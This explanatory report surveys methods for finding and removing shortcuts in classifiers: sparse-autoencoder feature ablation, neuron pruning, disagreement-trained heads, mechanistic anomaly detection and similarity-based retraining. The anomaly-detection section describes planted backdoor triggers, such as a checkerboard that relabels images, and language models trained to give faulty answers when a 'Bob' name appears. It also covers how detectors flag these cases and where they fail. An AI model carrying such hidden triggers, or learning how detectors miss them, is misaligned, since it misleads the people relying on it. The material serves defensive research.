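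Trying more descriptions also raises the risk of a false positive. If an investigator tests 100 worthless descriptions at the usual 5% significance level, about five will pass by chance, and a language model can propose 100 in a minute. To guard against this, investigators can retest the passing descriptions on new images, as Delavari and colleagues did. The naive-reader test can then measure how much of the cue each remaining description conveys.

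## Telling apart two models that give the same answers

Editing an image can reveal whether a classifier relies on a cue, but only if someone suspects the cue and can alter it. Suppose two classifiers give the same answer on every X-ray in a hospital's collection. One relies on a shadow in the lung and the other on a trace from the scanner, and the two cues always appear together there. The labelled images therefore give no reason to prefer either classifier.

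In symbols, C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every image x that the hospital has, although the two differ on some images that it will receive later. Developers of early COVID-19 detectors came close to this when they took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. Christiano's direct translator and human simulator likewise give the same answer to any question that people can answer. In the strict version of the problem, the overseer has no images on which the classifiers disagree. In a milder version, the overseer has some, but nobody has labelled them.

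Most remedies for shortcuts need labelled examples in which the shortcut fails. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) object to this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, arguing that a shortcut is a problem because nobody intended it, however well it predicts the label. They look instead inside the model, where two classifiers that give the same answers may still do different calculations.

### Removing what a person judges irrelevant

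Marks and colleagues worked with text. They trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses based on short professional biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

To break the model's activations into parts that people can interpret, they used *sparse autoencoders*. Like the transcoder behind the concept circuits, these rewrite activations as a list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each activation x becomes

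x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε,

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, fᵢ is how active that feature is, b is a constant and ε is whatever the features fail to capture. The method, called SHIFT, then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with the largest effects. This left 67.
2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each feature most, along with the words that the feature makes more or less likely, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender.
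3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biographies.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is the classifier's accuracy when scored against the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% means gender has no influence. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

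| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training data contained no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Human judgement was also at least as good at choosing which features to remove as an automatic procedure that used the balanced labels.

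This demonstration is convincing, but the case is easy. Anyone who sees a feature respond to "she" and "her" can tell that it should not decide whether someone is a nurse. The researchers had also planted the shortcut themselves. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people were much less likely to reject a faulty classifier when they had no warning about the planted cue.

SHIFT is easier for the inspector than writing a description, because the inspector only has to decide whether a feature is relevant. It should work well for overlooked cues, since the images that most strongly activate a feature show the inspector the same difference repeatedly. It could also work for some tacit cues, if an expert can recognise what the images share without being able to describe it. If the cue is invisible, however, the images would look unrelated to the inspector, who could not judge whether the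 feature is relevant.

The inspector then needs a rule for features that nobody recognises. Keeping them all leaves the shortcut in place. Removing them all would remove the scanner trace in the two-hospital example, which would lower accuracy by ten points at the first hospital but raise it by far more at the second. If the unrecognised feature were instead a real sign of disease that doctors had not yet discovered, and just as reliable everywhere, removing it would lower accuracy by ten points at both hospitals. The inspector cannot use SHIFT to tell these cases apart.

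It can also remove a harmless cue that people recognise. The test data were balanced, so using gender could not improve accuracy on them. Among real nurses and professors, gender carries some information, and a classifier without it would probably be slightly less accurate overall. Whether that is a loss depends on what people want the classifier for.

The leftover term ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and a faint cue captured only there would have no feature to inspect. An inspector may also fail to recognize what a feature represents, even when it has a plausible name. A feature for "signs of pneumonia" and one for "what a radiologist would call pneumonia" would respond to the same X-rays wherever radiologists are right, so the inspector would face the original problem again, this time with features instead of models.

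### Whether shortcuts have neurons of their own

A shortcut is much easier to remove if it occupies parts of the network that do nothing else. Marks and colleagues found that individual neurons were poor units to remove. Essentially none were interpretable, so the researchers gave up on having people judge them. Even when balanced labels guided the choice, removing neurons worked much worse than removing features.

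In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) used photographs of skin lesions in which a coloured calibration patch appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For testing, they pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions. A standard convolutional network recognised 57% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with one.

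They then measured the share of each neuron's heat map that fell on the patch, averaged over 50 images, for neurons in the last layer before the output. In the convolutional network, this share ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded almost entirely to the patch and some almost entirely to the lesion, but many switched between the two from one image to the next. In a vision transformer, the average share was only 0.23, and they found no clear set of patch neurons. Some of its attention heads, the components that relate one part of an image to another, linked the lesion with the patch.

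Switching off the convolutional network's patch neurons (those that scored above 0.7) had little effect. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose from 37% to 40%, while accuracy on benign lesions without one fell from 92% to 90%.

Retraining the last layer on data with balanced groups worked much better. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 37% to 71%, though average accuracy fell by six points. The average patch score of the neurons still in use hardly changed (0.40 before, 0.39 after), so the improvement evidently came from combining the neurons differently, and the network still contained the information about patches. A vision transformer's worst-group accuracy rose even more, from 16% to 76%, again without a drop in its patch score.

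In another experiment, Le and colleagues froze the convolutional network's weights and used training data without patches to search for connections to switch off. The pruned network treated lesions with and without a patch almost alike, but it recognised 49% of malignant lesions without a patch, down from 57%. They conclude that the connections that encoded patches also held information about malignancy. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. In the original training set, about 20% of lesions without a patch were malignant, compared with 12% overall, so the absence of a patch was itself evidence of malignancy.

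Shortcut and intended features are therefore only partly separate in convolutional networks, and hardly at all in the neurons of this transformer, so pruning a shortcut will probably damage something useful. The scores also depend on heat maps and on a person outlining the shortcut in each image, which is possible for a coloured patch but not for a compression trace.

### Training models to disagree

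Another approach needs no description of either feature, provided that somebody can collect unlabelled images on which the intended feature and the shortcut predict different answers. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training images, but the heads must give unrelated answers on the unlabelled ones. If the training set shows cows on grass and camels on sand, for example, one head may learn the animal and another the background. These two heads would then disagree about a cow in the desert, and one correct label for that picture would indicate which to keep.

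The training objective adds three terms:

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ).

L is the ordinary loss of head fᵢ on the labelled images. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. R keeps each head from giving the same answer to every image, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. The objective favours unrelated answers over opposite ones because a head could always give the opposite answer to another while using exactly the same feature.

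After training, people label the images on which the heads disagree most (16 by default) and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs where the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Disagreement training |
|---|---|---|---|
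| Water bird or land bird | Background | 60.5%, 7.0% | 87.6%, 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 70.9%, 57.0% | 90.8%, 85.6% |
| "Attractive" face | Smile | 73.1%, 41.1% | 79.5%, 68.5% |

The comparison with ordinary training favours the new method, because ordinary training had no access to the unlabelled images or the extra labels. In a fairer control, two networks were trained separately and the better one was chosen by the same procedure. Its worst-group accuracy on the birds was only 36.0%, because both networks had learned the background. Having two models is therefore of little use unless something makes them differ.

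The gains were smaller in a realistic medical test. For pneumothorax, the AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a chest drain and barely changed for those with one. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training labels, the method identified tumours with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. It did badly on the standard version of the face data, where the shortcut was imperfect, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a rival method tuned using group labels.

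The method suits cues that people cannot put into words, because nobody has to see or name them. In the two-hospital example, one head might learn the shadow and the other the trace. When the heads disagree on an image from the second hospital, the one that learned the shadow is right 85% of the time. With labels for 16 of these images, the hospital would choose the wrong head less than once in a thousand attempts.

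The same procedure would choose the trace if the labelled images came from the first hospital, where the trace is right in 77% of disagreements. This is an advantage when a cue is harmless, because the procedure will keep a head that relies on an unexplained but dependable cue, whereas an inspector using SHIFT might have removed the cue. But the choice is reliable only to the extent that the labelled images resemble those people will later use the model on.

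For the same reason, the method does not work for questions that people cannot settle. The images on which the heads disagree may be the ones that doctors cannot read. If doctors can read some of them, the hospital could label those, but it would have to assume that the head that does better on them also does better on the rest.

Training two heads to give unrelated answers will make at least one of them worse if the cues they use are both good on the unlabelled images. Suppose that half of the unlabelled patients are sick and that two heads, using different cues, are each right for 90% of all the patients. They must agree on at least 80% of patients, while unrelated heads that call half the patients sick would agree on only 50%.

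It is also hard to know how many heads to use. Lee and colleagues built pictures from four smaller images, each of which predicted the label perfectly, and checked whether any head had learned each one. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the easiest image, a handwritten digit, but only 53.4% for the hardest, a photograph of an object. Guessing gives 50%, and a network trained on the photographs alone scored 68.7%. If the intended feature is the hardest to learn, all the heads may learn shortcuts, and labelling the disputed images would only identify the best of them.

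### Flagging an unusual route to an answer

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* leaves the model unchanged and tries to flag individual answers that it reached in an unusual way. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center wrote in 2022 and which returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. In ordinary cases, the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a diamond is there and reflects light into the lens. If a thief leaves a fake, the predicted picture is the same, but this explanation no longer holds. A detector that had the normal explanation could flag the prediction without any information about fakes.

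This differs from looking for strange images, because a model may process a familiar-looking picture in an unusual way, or a strange picture in the usual way. ARC wants to measure how much of an unusually high or low output the normal explanation accounts for. It acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", so researchers have tested cruder substitutes.

Many of these tests use a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that somebody plants during training. A network might classify photographs normally but label any with a small checkerboard in the corner as an aeroplane. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect such cases with a small set of trusted images on which the network is known to behave normally. They make many copies of the network with slightly different parameters and record how the loss on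 each image varies across them. If a new image depends on the same parts of the network as some trusted images, their losses should rise and fall together, so the method flags a new image when this correlation is weak.

The method averaged 0.93, on a scale where 1 is best, across a standard collection of backdoor tests covering seven attacks and four sets of images, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. It needs neither a description of the trigger nor the original training data. Keenan and colleagues also report preliminary success with adversarial images and with images unlike the training data.

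This may not carry over well to ordinary shortcuts. Keenan and colleagues say they succeeded because a hidden backdoor must depend on parameter changes that barely affect normal images, or else somebody would notice the damage. But a network that has learned a shortcut from its training data uses it on normal images all the time. If every trusted X-ray contains the scanner trace and the network relies on it, that is how the network normally reaches a diagnosis. If a healthy patient's X-ray carries the trace, the network could misdiagnose the patient in the same way, and no alarm would be raised. To avoid this, people would have to supply trusted images on which the model uses the intended feature, and they can hardly check that if they do not know about the cue.

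Results on language models have been mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". They trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The average AUC was between 0.86 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic problem, but on judging the sentiment of a text it was 0.49 for one model and 0.53 for the other, which is no better than guessing.

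An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any unfamiliar name. Detectors had apparently been relying on this shortcut, because when Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind, detection became harder, or at best no easier, on every task but one.

The same group, EleutherAI, had hoped that tracing which parts of a model affect its answer would work better than looking for unusual activations, but its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that it did not do so consistently. The update also reports that standard techniques detected adversarial images in image classifiers fairly easily, though the team did not try images designed to evade the detector. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* attributes much of the variation in performance to how far apart the Alice and Bob cases lie in the model's activations.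 This suggests that a shortcut that barely changes the activations would be hard to catch.

Flagging does not change the classifier's accuracy, but someone has to review the flagged answers. Suppose a model reaches 100 of 10,000 answers by an unusual route, and a detector catches 90 of these while also flagging 5% of the others. Staff would have to review 585 cases, 495 of them false alarms. Even a true alarm shows only that the route was unusual. A harmless cue that is rare among the trusted images would trigger the detector as readily as a harmful one, and on a question that people cannot answer, reviewers could not tell which kind of cue the model had used.

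### Training on human judgements of similarity

People can also influence which features a model uses without describing any of them, by judging which pictures are alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), an article from Google DeepMind, describes how such judgments can change a vision model. Participants see three pictures and choose the odd one out. When the pictures show a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but many vision models choose the cat, apparently because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

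Researchers already had millions of such choices, but they covered only a few thousand pictures, too few for retraining a large model without spoiling its other skills. The team therefore worked in three steps:

1. They froze a large model and trained a small add-on to reproduce the human choices.
2. They used this "teacher" to make millions of similar choices about a million other pictures.
3. They retrained other models, the "students", on the teacher's choices.

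After retraining, the students agreed with people much more often, and were most uncertain on the sets of pictures that people took longest to decide about. Lampinen and Greff also report that the students became more accurate when learning a new category from one picture and when tested on kinds of picture that differed from their training data. This gives some hope that retraining reduces reliance on coarse shortcuts such as backgrounds, but a general improvement doesn't show which cues the students stopped using.

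The effect on faint cues is less certain. Two copies of a photograph with different compression look the same to a person, so a model that matched human judgement perfectly would treat them alike. But training on choices between a fox, a starfish and a cat does little directly to stop a model from using compression traces. Random augmentation, or adversarial training against the traces, targets them more directly. The students also learn from a teacher model that imitates people, so they could pick up any shortcut it uses to make its choices.

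If the method did remove everything that people do not perceive, it would remove useful cues along with harmful ones. Ophthalmologists who had not been trained to tell a man's retina from a woman's could not do so, so their similarity judgements would ignore the difference. A network retrained to match those judgements closely could lose that cue, although it probably comes from the eye itself.
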